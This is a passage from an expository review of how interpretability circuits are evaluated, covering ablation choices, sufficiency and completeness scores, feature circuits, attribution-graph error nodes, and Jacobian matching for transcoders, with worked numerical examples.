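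Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested how much such choices affect the sufficiency score. They reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two used exactly the same ablation method. They then rescored the indirect-object circuit, expressing $F(C)$ as a percentage of $F(M)$. The original 87% came from mean ablation of whole heads at specific token positions.

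Ablating edges (the connections between components) instead of whole heads gave substantially higher scores. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads. Ablating at every token position, without the circuit's exceptions, also lowered the scores. Miller and colleagues consider ablating edges at specific positions the closest combination to the original hypothesis. Its median score was well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

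The order of averaging and dividing also affects the score. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Dividing first, prompt by prompt, gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. On the real data, dividing first gave substantially higher scores, and a few prompts reached tens of thousands of percent.

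Averaging first also lets errors cancel. A circuit that doubled the logit difference on half the prompts and reduced it to zero on the other half could have a perfect sufficiency score. Miller and colleagues found large variation between prompts for the indirect-object circuit, so its average of 87% is a poor description of many individual prompts. They recommend reporting the worst case too.

Some of these choices change what counts as the task. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that the program Tracr compiled from a known algorithm, so its circuit wasn't in doubt. The model calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection has to be in the circuit, but resample ablation replaces it with an identical copy,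 so the connection can be left out.

An earlier study evaluated three automatic discovery methods against the circuit required under zero ablation. The methods used resample ablation, and they appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues compared them with the circuit required under resample ablation instead, and made all three work on edges, each method recovered the circuit perfectly. For the indirect-object task, Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation to researchers who want the circuit to include the decision to output a name at all, and mean ablation to those who take that decision as given.

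Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, is a stricter method. It treats every path from input to output as separate, so it can test a claim about one chain of steps without disturbing other chains that share components with it. But the number of paths grows exponentially with depth, and GPT-2 small has about $10^{17}$ even ignoring token positions. Such tests are often intractable, so Miller and colleagues left them out of their experiments.

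### Comparing circuits with chance

A gap of 0.46 is hard to judge without knowing how other circuits would score. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turned the criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. Two were compiled with Tracr. Researchers discovered the other four in trained models: the indirect-object circuit, a "greater-than" circuit in GPT-2 small that completes a date range with a later year, and two circuits in small attention-only transformers. Of those two, the induction circuit continues repeated text, and the docstring circuit fills in variable names in the documentation of Python code.

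Three of the tests are deliberately strict:

- *Equivalence* requires the circuit and the full model to outperform each other about equally often. The circuit has to win on between 40% and 60% of inputs, allowing for chance.
- *Independence* requires that once the circuit has been removed, the score of what remains is statistically unrelated to the full model's score.
- *Minimality* compares each edge with edges that the researchers assume to be irrelevant. They add a random path to the circuit, remove one of its edges and record the change. Every real edge should matter more than most of these.

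| Circuit | Inputs on which the circuit beats the full model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | None (identical scores) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Indirect object | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The docstring entry is unclear because Shi and colleagues count it as a pass in their main text but report in an appendix that fewer than half of the circuit's edges matter more than the random ones.

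A circuit can fail the equivalence test and still be close to the model. The test counts wins and ignores their size, so a circuit that was always worse by a tiny amount would fail. Passing the independence test is also weak evidence, because a circuit passes if the test finds no relationship, and a test with little statistical power would often miss one that exists. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often this happens.

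In practical terms, the minimality result means that about 20% of the indirect-object circuit's edges, and about half of the greater-than circuit's, could be removed with little effect on how well each circuit matched the model. Wang and colleagues had found that every head mattered in some context, but they tested heads rather than edges and looked for a context that favoured each head.

The discovered circuits do much better on two looser tests that compare them with random circuits. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits matched the full model more closely than random circuits containing 90% of its edges, though a random circuit of that size can still lack an edge that the task depends on. Removing any of the four discovered circuits also did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size drawn from the rest of the model.

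In the removal test with resample ablation, however, ablating the entire model unexpectedly did less damage than ablating only the circuit, for both GPT-2 circuits. This didn't happen with zero ablation. Resampling every activation is the same as running the model on the corrupted prompt, which still produces a coherent prediction. Resampling only some activations mixes two prompts, and the result can be further from the original output than the corrupted prompt's output is. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge it by.

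### Circuit size and the rest of the output

All these scores also depend on circuit size. A larger circuit is usually more sufficient, and the full model is perfectly sufficient, so a method can score higher simply by keeping more edges. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) therefore summarises a method's performance over circuits of many sizes. It also includes a model with a known circuit, so researchers can check directly whether a method finds the right edges.

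There is more than one way to summarise a method's scores across circuit sizes. Suppose its circuits recover 60%, 120% and 100% of the model's performance at three sizes. The average recovery is 93%. The average distance from 100% is 20 percentage points, because the 120% counts as an error instead of partly offsetting the 60%. Average recovery is suitable for finding components that help with a task, but average distance is the better summary if the goal is a circuit that behaves like the model.

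A task score such as the logit difference still covers only a small part of the output. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, asked how large a subgraph has to be to reproduce the full distribution over next tokens. They tested ten language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on about 5,000 short passages from Wikipedia. Their method, s-Trace, starts at the final prediction and works backwards. At each step it adds the available edge that contributes the largest share of its target's input, until it has used up a budget of $s$ edges. The researchers then set all other edges to zero and compare the outputs using the total variation distance:

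$$\delta_{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v |P(v) - \hat{P}(v)|.$$

This is the amount of probability that would have to move between tokens to make the two distributions equal. It is 0.40 in the earlier three-token example, because 40 percentage points moved from the second token to the third, even though the top token stayed the same.

About 0.1% of the edges were enough to recover the model's most likely token. With 1% of the edges, the subgraph recovered 40–60% of the probability mass, and recovering more took roughly ten times as many edges. So a subgraph that recovers the most likely token can still be far too small to reproduce the rest of the model's prediction. Inputs on which the model was less certain tended to need larger subgraphs, though the correlation was modest (0.22 on average). A circuit study that uses only confident predictions may therefore make the model's computation look sparser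 than it usually is.

Even 0.1% of the edges is a large number. Kervadec and colleagues count about 5 million edges for a 100-token input to a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, so 0.1% is about 5,000 and 1% is about 50,000. Few people could read a circuit of that size. Better search methods might find smaller subgraphs that work equally well, since s-Trace ranks edges by the size of their contributions without testing their effects. Zero ablation may also have inflated these percentages, because some edges may be needed only for the constant values they carry.

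The researchers also ran the opposite test, removing the selected MLP and attention edges from the full model and keeping the rest. Removing very small sets did little harm, but the output deteriorated quickly once the set reached about 0.01% of the edges. This shows that the selected edges matter as a group, but not that each one is needed. Unlike the completeness test of Wang and colleagues, it also doesn't check whether the subgraph and the full model behave similarly when the same parts are removed from both.

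## The same criteria applied to feature circuits and attribution graphs

The indirect-object circuit consists of attention heads, which are parts of the model itself. Learned features only approximate the model's activations, so a circuit built from them leaves a remainder. Anyone who tests such a circuit for sufficiency has to decide whether to count the remainder as part of the circuit, and the score can depend heavily on that decision.

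### Feature circuits in a small language model

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, applied the criteria to the features of sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M, a six-layer language model. Each autoencoder splits an activation $x$ into

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x),$$

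where $f_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$, $v_i$ its direction, $b$ a constant vector and $\epsilon(x)$ the reconstruction error. The right-hand side equals $x$ exactly, so researchers can treat features and errors as parts of the model and ablate either.

The task was subject-verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model should prefer "does" to "do", although the nearest noun is plural. The performance measure $m$ is the difference between the log probabilities of the two verb forms. Marks and colleagues used gradients to estimate each node's effect on $m$ and kept the nodes above a threshold. Their sufficiency score for a circuit $C$, which they call faithfulness, is

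$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}.$$

Here $m(M)$ is the full model's performance, $m(C)$ is its performance when every node outside the circuit takes its average value at that token position, and $m(\emptyset)$ is its performance when all nodes take their average values. A score of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the averages alone.

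The baseline $m(\emptyset)$ matters when the averages already favour one answer. If $m(M) = 3$, $m(C) = 2$ and $m(\emptyset) = 1$, the circuit keeps two thirds of the full model's performance but only half of its improvement over the baseline. Wang and colleagues didn't subtract this baseline when they reported 87% for the indirect-object circuit.

Marks and colleagues measured the score only from layer 2 onwards because nodes in the earliest layers mostly respond to particular words, and the test sentences contained different words from the sentences used to find the circuit. This is reasonable, but it means the circuit doesn't have to account for the earliest processing.

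Feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, whereas neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to explain half. However, counting nodes favours the feature circuits, because an error node holds an entire vector while a neuron holds a single number. Marks and colleagues therefore also tested the feature circuits without error nodes.

### What happens when the errors go

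Removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model and lowered the best score any circuit could reach. Removing the attention and MLP errors did less damage, probably because an MLP autoencoder affects only what one MLP adds, whereas everything passed between layers goes through the residual stream.

The paper's evaluation of the individual autoencoders fits this explanation. The table shows how much the model's next-token loss rose when a reconstruction replaced the activation at one site.

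| Site | Variance explained, by layer | Rise in loss, by layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs | 83–92% | 0.01–0.05 |
| MLP outputs | 85–99% | 0.06–0.15 |
| Residual stream | 85–96% | 0.24–0.58 |

The residual-stream autoencoders explain about as much variance as the others, but their errors degrade the model's performance several times more. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the feature circuits rely on an uninterpreted remainder, and that reconstruction accuracy alone doesn't show what it does.

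In a feature circuit, the original attention heads and MLPs still compute every activation, and the autoencoder only splits the result into features and an error. Ablating an early feature therefore changes later errors as well as later features, so error nodes can have incoming edges. In an attribution graph, the error is a constant taken from the run without interventions, so keeping it supplies part of the original result even if the circuit has lost the information that produced it.

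### Testing what the circuit leaves behind

Like Chen and colleagues, Marks and colleagues test completeness by removing the whole circuit. They apply their formula to what remains, $M \setminus C$, so the ideal score is 0. Ablating a few nodes from the feature circuits eliminated the model's performance, even with every error node in place, while eliminating it with neurons took hundreds of ablations.

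The model can't do the task without the features, even when the errors are kept, and it does much worse when the features are kept but the residual-stream errors are removed.

This is a special case of Wang and colleagues' ablation completeness criterion, in which the removed subset $K$ is the whole circuit. It compares $F(\emptyset)$ with $F(M \setminus C)$, and their difference is the numerator of the complement's score. It does not test any other subset.

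A circuit can have perfect sufficiency and completeness scores and still omit a backup component. Suppose a model succeeds when component X works together with either A or B. The circuit {A, X} succeeds by itself, so its sufficiency score is 1. Its complement contains only B, which fails without X, so the circuit's completeness score is 0, which is also perfect. But if a researcher removes A from both the circuit and the full model, the circuit fails while the model still succeeds, because it can use B.

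### A readable circuit with a score of 0.21

Marks and colleagues set a relatively high threshold to get a circuit small enough to label by hand. For sentences like the one about the athlete, this left 86 nodes. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the start of the clause that follows it, and others promote a matching verb form. The circuit's sufficiency score was 0.21, so the part people could read accounted for about a fifth of the performance.

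The score of 0.21 is for the 86-node circuit and may not hold for the other circuits interpreted in the paper. The 2024 version also shows labelled circuits for three other sentence structures, two of them found with a higher threshold, but gives no sufficiency score for any of them. One shares over 85% of its features with the 86-node circuit, so its score may be similar. The finding that fewer than 100 nodes explain most of the performance comes from a sweep over thresholds for all four structures, and sentences with an intervening clause may need more nodes than the others.

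A circuit can be useful without being sufficient. In another experiment, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. They found a circuit of 67 features and ablated the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. On biographies balanced by gender, the classifier's accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while its agreement with the person's gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. This worked because the circuit contained the features behind the gender bias, and it didn't have to reproduce the whole classifier to do so.

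### One prompt, frozen attention, stored errors

Attribution graphs are harder to test in this way, partly because each graph describes one prompt, while the circuit criteria average over a task. The graph for a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas includes features for Texas, which would probably be inactive on a prompt about Oakland. So a fixed set of features can't serve as the circuit for "name the capital of the state containing this city" unless it includes features for every state. Researchers can build a separate circuit for each prompt, or group features by role, so that the "state" group contains Texas features on one prompt and California features on another. Mean ablation also needs a set of comparable prompts to average over, which a single graph doesn't provide.

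Frozen attention is another obstacle. If the test keeps the original attention patterns, the circuit benefits from the components that produced them, even after the researcher ablates those components. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the frozen pattern already points to "Sally", so a circuit could pass without the step that finds the right position. If the model recomputes attention instead, the ablations may change the patterns in ways the graph doesn't describe, and a good account of the MLP features may fail the test.

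Researchers can also run the test in either the original model or the local replacement model. *DifFRACT* argues for ablating features in the original model, because the effects of an ablation in the local replacement model match the graph by definition. It ablates features in an image generator and compares the effects on other features with the graph's predictions, so its test doesn't show whether a pruned graph is sufficient.

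The stored errors create the third obstacle, because keeping them and removing them are different tests. Suppose a local replacement model has three active features, A, B and D, and that A and D get all their input from tokens. A contributes 0.8 to B's input and an error node contributes 0.4. B's threshold is 1.0, so B switches on with an activation of 1.2 and adds 3.0 to the difference between the right answer's logit and a wrong one's. D adds another 1.0. The full difference is 4.0, and it is 0 with everything ablated. The normalised scores are:

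| Features left in place | Errors kept | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and D | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| A and B | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With the errors kept, the circuit {A, B} is three times as good as {D}. With the errors removed, B's input falls to 0.8, below its threshold, so B switches off and {A, B} does nothing, which ranks it below {D}.

The replacement score of this graph is 0.75. The score attributes a third of B's influence to the error node because a third of B's input comes from that node. But removing the error takes away all of B's effect, so even the complete set of features scores only 0.25. A high replacement score therefore doesn't guarantee that the features can produce the output without the errors.

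Errors that write directly to the output can inflate a circuit's score if the baseline $m(\emptyset)$ omits them. For example, if the errors supply 2.0 of a total difference of 4.0 and stay in place when the circuit is evaluated, a circuit with no features scores 0.5. If the baseline also keeps the errors, the same circuit scores 0. A study that keeps the errors should therefore state whether its baseline includes them.

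Keeping the errors is reasonable when testing which features matter, given that part of the computation is unexplained. Removing them shows whether the explained part is enough. Keeping every feature and removing every error is close to running the full replacement model on the prompt, except that attention and normalisation are frozen.

### Simplified diagrams and parallel routes

Ameisen and colleagues don't score their simplified diagrams, which omit "boring" parts. A diagram of how the model gets from Dallas to Austin may omit the features that make it continue with a place name. Ablating the omitted features would ruin the output without showing that the diagram is wrong.

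The choice of performance measure could reduce this problem. Marks and colleagues score the difference between two verb forms, so a feature that raises both equally does not change the score. A test of the Dallas diagram could similarly compare the logits of "Austin" and another capital. Mean ablation over similar prompts would also help, because it preserves what those prompts have in common.

Ameisen and colleagues consider necessity too strict a requirement because a model can produce the same answer through parallel mechanisms. If Haiku's direct association between Dallas and Austin were strong enough by itself, ablating the Texas features wouldn't change the answer, even though the model uses them.

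Single ablations can still reveal parallel routes when each route matters individually. For example, on the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph for the 18-layer model has one path from the words about sport and another from the name. Suppressing the features at the start of either path had a large effect on the logit for "basketball" and a smaller effect on the other path's features.

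Redundancy is also a problem for automatic pruning. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) compares ways of choosing a fixed number of CLT features for a circuit, and scores circuits of up to 800 features on faithfulness and on how well they preserve the model's behaviour. One method ranks features by ablating them one at a time. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had any effect when ablated alone, so the method ranked the rest at random.

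Gradient-based rankings did better. The gap between the ranking methods narrowed as circuits grew, and the methods gave similar results at about 400 features or more. At that size, a good score is weak evidence that a method has identified the most important features. The paper concentrates on circuits of up to 200 features, which it describes as more suitable for people to interpret.

### Matched random controls

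Birardi and Paulo suppress and amplify labelled groups of features, as in the Austin experiment, rather than ablating everything outside their graphs. The rest of the model runs normally, with attention unfrozen. Besides the switches to Austin, they tested every pair of 50 states (changing Indianapolis to Saint Paul, for example) and three other kinds of question: who wrote the book a character appears in, who founded the company behind a product, and what the first name of a painting's artist is.

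Each intervention had a control with the same number of features in each layer, chosen at random from outside all the relevant groups. The table shows how often the model's continuation contained the first piece of the new answer.

| Type of question | Pairs tested | Labelled groups | Matched random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Book characters | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
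| Products | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Paintings | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

A second control ignored the labels and selected the most influential features in the graph until their total influence matched that of the labelled groups. It succeeded on only 4.2% of the capital pairs and 4.4% of the book pairs, so the labels contain information that high influence alone doesn't provide.

The success rates are somewhat inflated because, for each pair, the researchers tried seven combinations of labelled groups, searched for a strength that worked, and counted the best result. They also searched over strengths for the random control, but took the best of only three draws. This difference is far too small to explain a gap as large as the one for state capitals.

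The controls also show why suppressing the original answer is poor evidence. In three of the four domains, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled groups did, but they rarely produced the intended new one. The random features would have scored better on a test that measured only how much less likely the original answer became.

### Circuits without error nodes

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, avoid the error-node problem by using the model's own MLP neurons, which leave no reconstruction error, so there is only one sufficiency test. They apply the formulas of Marks and colleagues to the same four agreement tasks on Llama 3.1 8B. To score a circuit, they set the neurons outside it to their average values in the original model and let everything else run. The attention heads stay in place, so the circuit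 covers only the MLPs, unlike the indirect-object circuit, which covered only attention heads.

About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect sufficiency and completeness scores on sentences not used to find the circuit. In Pythia-70M, 1,500 neurons explained only half of the model's performance, but the two studies used different models and defined "neuron" differently. Marks and colleagues counted individual coordinates of vectors such as an MLP's output, after its second matrix, as neurons. Arora and colleagues used the activations before that matrix, and found that circuits built from them were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from MLP outputs.

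A better way of ranking neurons closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders. The ranking uses gradients computed with attention patterns, normalisation and part of each MLP's nonlinearity frozen, much as in an attribution graph, but the final ablations run in the unmodified model. The autoencoders' reconstruction errors didn't put them at a disadvantage in the comparison, because an error node could join the circuit if its estimated effect was large enough.

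Arora and colleagues also tested the connections between neurons, which a set of neurons alone does not specify. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% sufficiency. So the task may depend on few neurons but involve far too many interactions among them for a person to read.

Their circuit for the Dallas question had a weaker test. An automatic search found 257 neurons, and the researchers selected 23 of them and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They changed the strength of one group at a time, and for five of the six groups this could change the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. This is good evidence that the groups affect the answer as their labels suggest, but it doesn't show that the 23 neurons could produce "Austin" with the other neurons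 ablated.

### Two meanings of "completeness"

A completeness of 0.9 is good for an attribution graph, where it means that most of the weighted input comes from tokens and features, but bad under the formula of Marks and colleagues, where it means that the model keeps 90% of its performance without the circuit. The table compares the two measures.

| | Graph completeness score | Ablation completeness |
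|---|---|---|
| What it counts | The share of incoming edge weight that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged over nodes by influence | The difference in performance between circuit and full model after both lose the same parts; in the complement test, the performance left after removing the whole circuit |
| Best value | 1 | 0 |
| How researchers obtain it | From the edge weights of one graph, without ablating anything | By ablating components, usually over many prompts for one task |
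| What it can miss | Backup features that are inactive on the prompt; how the model chose its attention patterns; an error node that keeps an important feature above its threshold | Subsets that nobody tests, including backups that depend on a component in the circuit; uninterpreted error nodes that count as part of the circuit; effects that the performance measure ignores |

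## The absolute-value example: identical outputs, different mechanism

Circuits in real language models are hard to check because the correct circuits aren't known. Olah's note on mechanistic faithfulness avoids this problem by training a transcoder to imitate a layer simple enough to write in one line. Under certain conditions, the transcoder learns a feature for something the layer doesn't represent.

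### A feature that the layer doesn't have

The original layer takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. It needs two ReLU units per input:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

For an input of 0.4, the first unit gives 0.4 and the second gives 0. For −0.4, the first gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. Each unit takes only one input, so each output depends only on its own input.

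In the training data, each input is either zero or, with a fixed probability, a random number between −1 and 1. The transcoder recovers the original units almost exactly on this data. Olah used a tanh sparsity penalty like the one in the CLT loss because transcoders trained with an ordinary L1 penalty learned duplicate features.

He then picked one point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, and made a fixed share of the training examples equal to it. The transcoder now learned a feature that adds

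$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\alpha\, p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output, where $\alpha$ and $b$ are constants. Olah calls this a datapoint feature. It fires when the input is close to $p$, and it writes $p$. The original layer has no unit for $p$ and handles the three ones separately, so the transcoder has memorised something that the layer never did. In a layer that really had memorised $p$, the same feature would be correct. Inspecting the feature can't settle which case applies.

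### Why it takes both repetition and sparsity

On the point $p$, the correct solution activates three features, while the datapoint feature alone produces the same output. Once the tanh penalty has levelled off, each active feature adds $\lambda$ to the loss, so memorising $p$ lowers the loss by $2\lambda$ each time $p$ appears. If $p$ makes up a fraction $r$ of the data, the average reduction per example is $2\lambda r$. Without a sparsity penalty, memorising $p$ has no benefit, since the three ordinary features already reproduce it perfectly. The benefit also almost never arises if $p$ isn't repeated. When Olah varied the sparsity penalty and the amount of repetition, their product determined whether datapoint features formed, as this calculation would suggest.

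Memorising $p$ also introduces errors on other inputs. If the three ordinary features still fired on $p$, the output would be (2, 2, 2), so those features have to change. The feature for the first input could, for example, read $x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}x_3$. This gives 1 on (1, 0, 0) and 0 on $p$, as needed. But on (0, −1, 0) it gives ½, so the transcoder writes ½ to the first output, where the right value is 0. Memorising $p$ is therefore worthwhile only if $p$ is common enough.

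When $p$ made up 5% of the data, a level Olah chose so that memorisation would be marginal, the transcoder learned one datapoint feature, and the features for the first three inputs rotated so that they did not activate on $p$.

To identify the features, Olah compared each one's contribution to the output, over many inputs, with a library of expected contributions: one for each original unit and one for memorisation. He also scored memorisation directly. If feature $f$ contributes $c$ to the output when the input is $p$, its score is

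$$m(f, p) = \text{ReLU}\!\left(c \cdot \hat{p} - \max_{j \le 3} c_j\right),$$

where $\hat{p}$ is $p$ scaled to length 1. The total over all features is the transcoder's memorisation. An ordinary feature contributes (1, 0, 0), so the expression in brackets is 0.58 − 1 and the score is 0. A datapoint feature contributes (1, 1, 1) and scores 1.73 − 1 = 0.73. Olah describes the measure as crude. It also requires knowing which point to look for, which researchers usually wouldn't with a real model.

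### A perfect match that fails nearby

An invented example with three inputs shows the problem. Let $p = (1, 1, 1)$, and suppose the only feature active near $p$ is $p \cdot \text{ReLU}(p \cdot x - 2)$. At $x = p$, $p \cdot x = 3$, so the feature's activation is 1 and the output is exactly right.

| Input | True output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |
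| (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | (0.7, 0.7, 0.7) |
| (1.1, 0.9, 1) | (1.1, 0.9, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |

Lowering one input lowers all three outputs. Lowering all three inputs has three times the effect it should, and raising one while lowering another has no effect.

The Jacobian shows this without trying particular changes. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\partial y_i / \partial x_j$, the rate at which output $i$ changes with input $j$. At $p$, the two Jacobians are

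$$J_{\text{orig}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{TC} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two matrices differ by 1 in each of the six off-diagonal entries, so the squared distance between them is 6. The first row of the second matrix shows that the first output depends equally on all three inputs, although two should be irrelevant.

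The scores of an attribution graph for $p$ would not show that its mechanism is wrong. The reconstruction error is zero, so there is no error node, and the replacement and completeness scores are both 1, as they are for the correct transcoder. In the correct transcoder's graph, all the influence on the first output comes from the first input, while in the graph for $p$ each input supplies a third. The replacement score is the same for both because it adds up the influence of all the inputs. A perturbation test would detect the mistake, since the incorrect transcoder's response to lowering the first input has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with the true response.

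### Training on the Jacobian

Olah suggests adding the difference between the Jacobians to the training loss:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{TC}\|_F^2,$$

the sum of the squared differences between entries. Training on derivatives as well as values is an old idea, which *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) traces back to work by Drucker and Le Cun in 1991.

He uses the Jacobian because different weights can describe the same computation, even though weights are the natural place to look for a mechanism. Doubling a unit's input weights and halving its output weights doesn't change what the layer does, and neither does reordering the units. Neither change affects the Jacobian. For a layer of ReLU units, the Jacobian at a given input is the sum, over the units active on that input, of each unit's output weights times its input weights.

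The match has to hold across many inputs, not just at one point. Suppose the input has two coordinates, and one feature reads and writes the direction (0.8, 0.6) while another reads and writes (−0.6, 0.8). At (1, 1), both features are active, their outputs add up to (1, 1), and their joint Jacobian is the identity, just as for the correct features. But at (1, 0), the second feature switches off, and the output is (0.64, 0.48) instead of (1, 0).

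Computing whole Jacobians would be very expensive. An MLP that reads and writes 4,000 numbers has a Jacobian with 16 million entries for every token. Olah's shortcut is to multiply both Jacobians by the same random vector $v$ and compare the results. If $D$ is the difference between the Jacobians and the entries of $v$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then

$$\mathbb{E}_v\|Dv\|^2 = \|D\|_F^2.$$

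Other ways of choosing $v$ only add a constant factor. Backpropagation can compute these products cheaply, without constructing either matrix.

In the three-input example, let each entry of $v$ be +1 or −1 at random. Of the eight possible vectors, the two whose entries all have the same sign give $\|Dv\|^2 = 12$, and the other six give 4. The average is 6, the exact squared distance. Any single estimate is off, but the errors average out over many training steps.

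In Olah's toy model, the extra term removed the datapoint feature, but the fix wasn't perfect because the features for the first three inputs were still slightly rotated.

### How a transcoder could game it, and why a perfect match may be wrong

A transcoder can also lower this loss without learning the right mechanism. In research on adversarial attacks, this problem is called gradient masking, where a model's derivatives change but its behaviour stays mostly the same. Olah observed a version in which features have large weights, and so large derivatives, but biases so negative that the features are barely active.

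In the invented example, we can keep the datapoint feature and add a feature with activation $\text{ReLU}(100x_1 - 99.99)$ that writes −0.01 to the second and third outputs. At $p$ its activation is 0.01, so it changes those outputs by −0.0001. But the derivative of its contribution to each is $100 \times (-0.01) = -1$, which cancels the false dependence on the first input. Two more features can do the same for the other inputs. The Jacobian at $p$ is then the identity, but each added feature switches off when its input falls below 0.9999, and the transcoder is about as wrong at (0.9, 1, 1) as before.

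An L1 penalty is small for these features because their activations are tiny. A penalty on the number of active features would favour the correct solution, which has three active features instead of four. The tanh penalty is closer to such a count, and Olah found that it helped significantly. He also suggests penalising each feature's contribution to the Jacobian, which is large here even when the feature activates weakly.

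Superposition, the sharing of neurons among concepts, is a reason not to want a transcoder to match the Jacobian exactly. In Olah's example, a feature is spread over ten neurons, and when it is active he expects the Jacobian to have one large singular value (the amount by which a matrix stretches one direction) and nine small ones. The large one comes from the feature, while the small ones are by-products of the other concepts that share its neurons. A transcoder that also matched the small values would be modelling noise.

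This makes Jacobian scores hard to interpret. Suppose the large singular value is 3 and the nine small ones are 1. If a transcoder captured the real feature perfectly and ignored the rest, the cosine similarity between its Jacobian and the original would be $3/\sqrt{18}$, or 0.71. A transcoder with a wrong mechanism could also score 0.71, and nobody knows what the right score would be for a real layer.

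Olah presents Jacobian matching as evidence that progress is possible and doesn't claim it is the best solution. He compares the note to a colleague presenting preliminary results for a few minutes at a lab meeting, and the note doesn't address how the ideas carry over to real models.

### Jacobians of real language models

As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a transcoder trained with Jacobian matching for a real language model. A July 2026 survey, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, still lists this method as a proposed solution to memorisation by transcoders.

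Compute is probably not the obstacle. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains two sparse autoencoders at once, on the input and output of a language model's MLP, and computes a Jacobian between their features at every training step. According to its announcement post, this takes about twice as long as training one standard autoencoder. However, the method has a different purpose. It pushes the Jacobian's entries towards zero so that each input feature affects few output features, and a sparse Jacobian may or may not be close to the original's. The short training time also depends on having few active features at each end, so that most of the matrix can be skipped.

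Researchers have measured how well ordinary transcoders match. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, compared Jacobians on the 18-layer model from *Circuit Tracing*. Their alternative to the transcoder, the MOLT, consists of sparsely active matrices instead of sparsely active directions:

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_t V_t\, x.$$

The first factor determines whether transform $t$ is active, and the matrix $U_tV_t$ acts on the whole input. At the same L0, MOLTs had a substantially higher Jacobian cosine similarity than transcoders. Larger transcoders also seemed to do worse than smaller ones, which agrees with the perturbation tests on CLTs, where the largest dictionaries were slightly less faithful.

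Lindsey and colleagues point out that the comparison favours MOLTs for a structural reason. Each active transcoder feature adds a rank-1 matrix to the Jacobian, so with 50 active features the Jacobian can respond to at most 50 independent directions. A single MOLT transform can have a rank in the hundreds. If Olah is right about superposition, part of the MOLT's gain could come from matching small singular values that aren't worth modelling. The update is preliminary and doesn't separate that part from the rest. Transcoders also match poorly on an open model, Gemma 3 4B, where Shabalin and Piotrowski found a cosine similarity of about 0.3.

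### When several explanations pass every test

The absolute-value example has a right answer, and it isn't the datapoint feature. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the standard tests would always single out one explanation. In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely, and they applied the same idea to mechanisms.

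They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough that they could test every possible circuit on its own, with everything else deleted, and they found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then listed the ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activations. Each circuit had 536 such readings on average, which gives more than 45,000 explanations in total.

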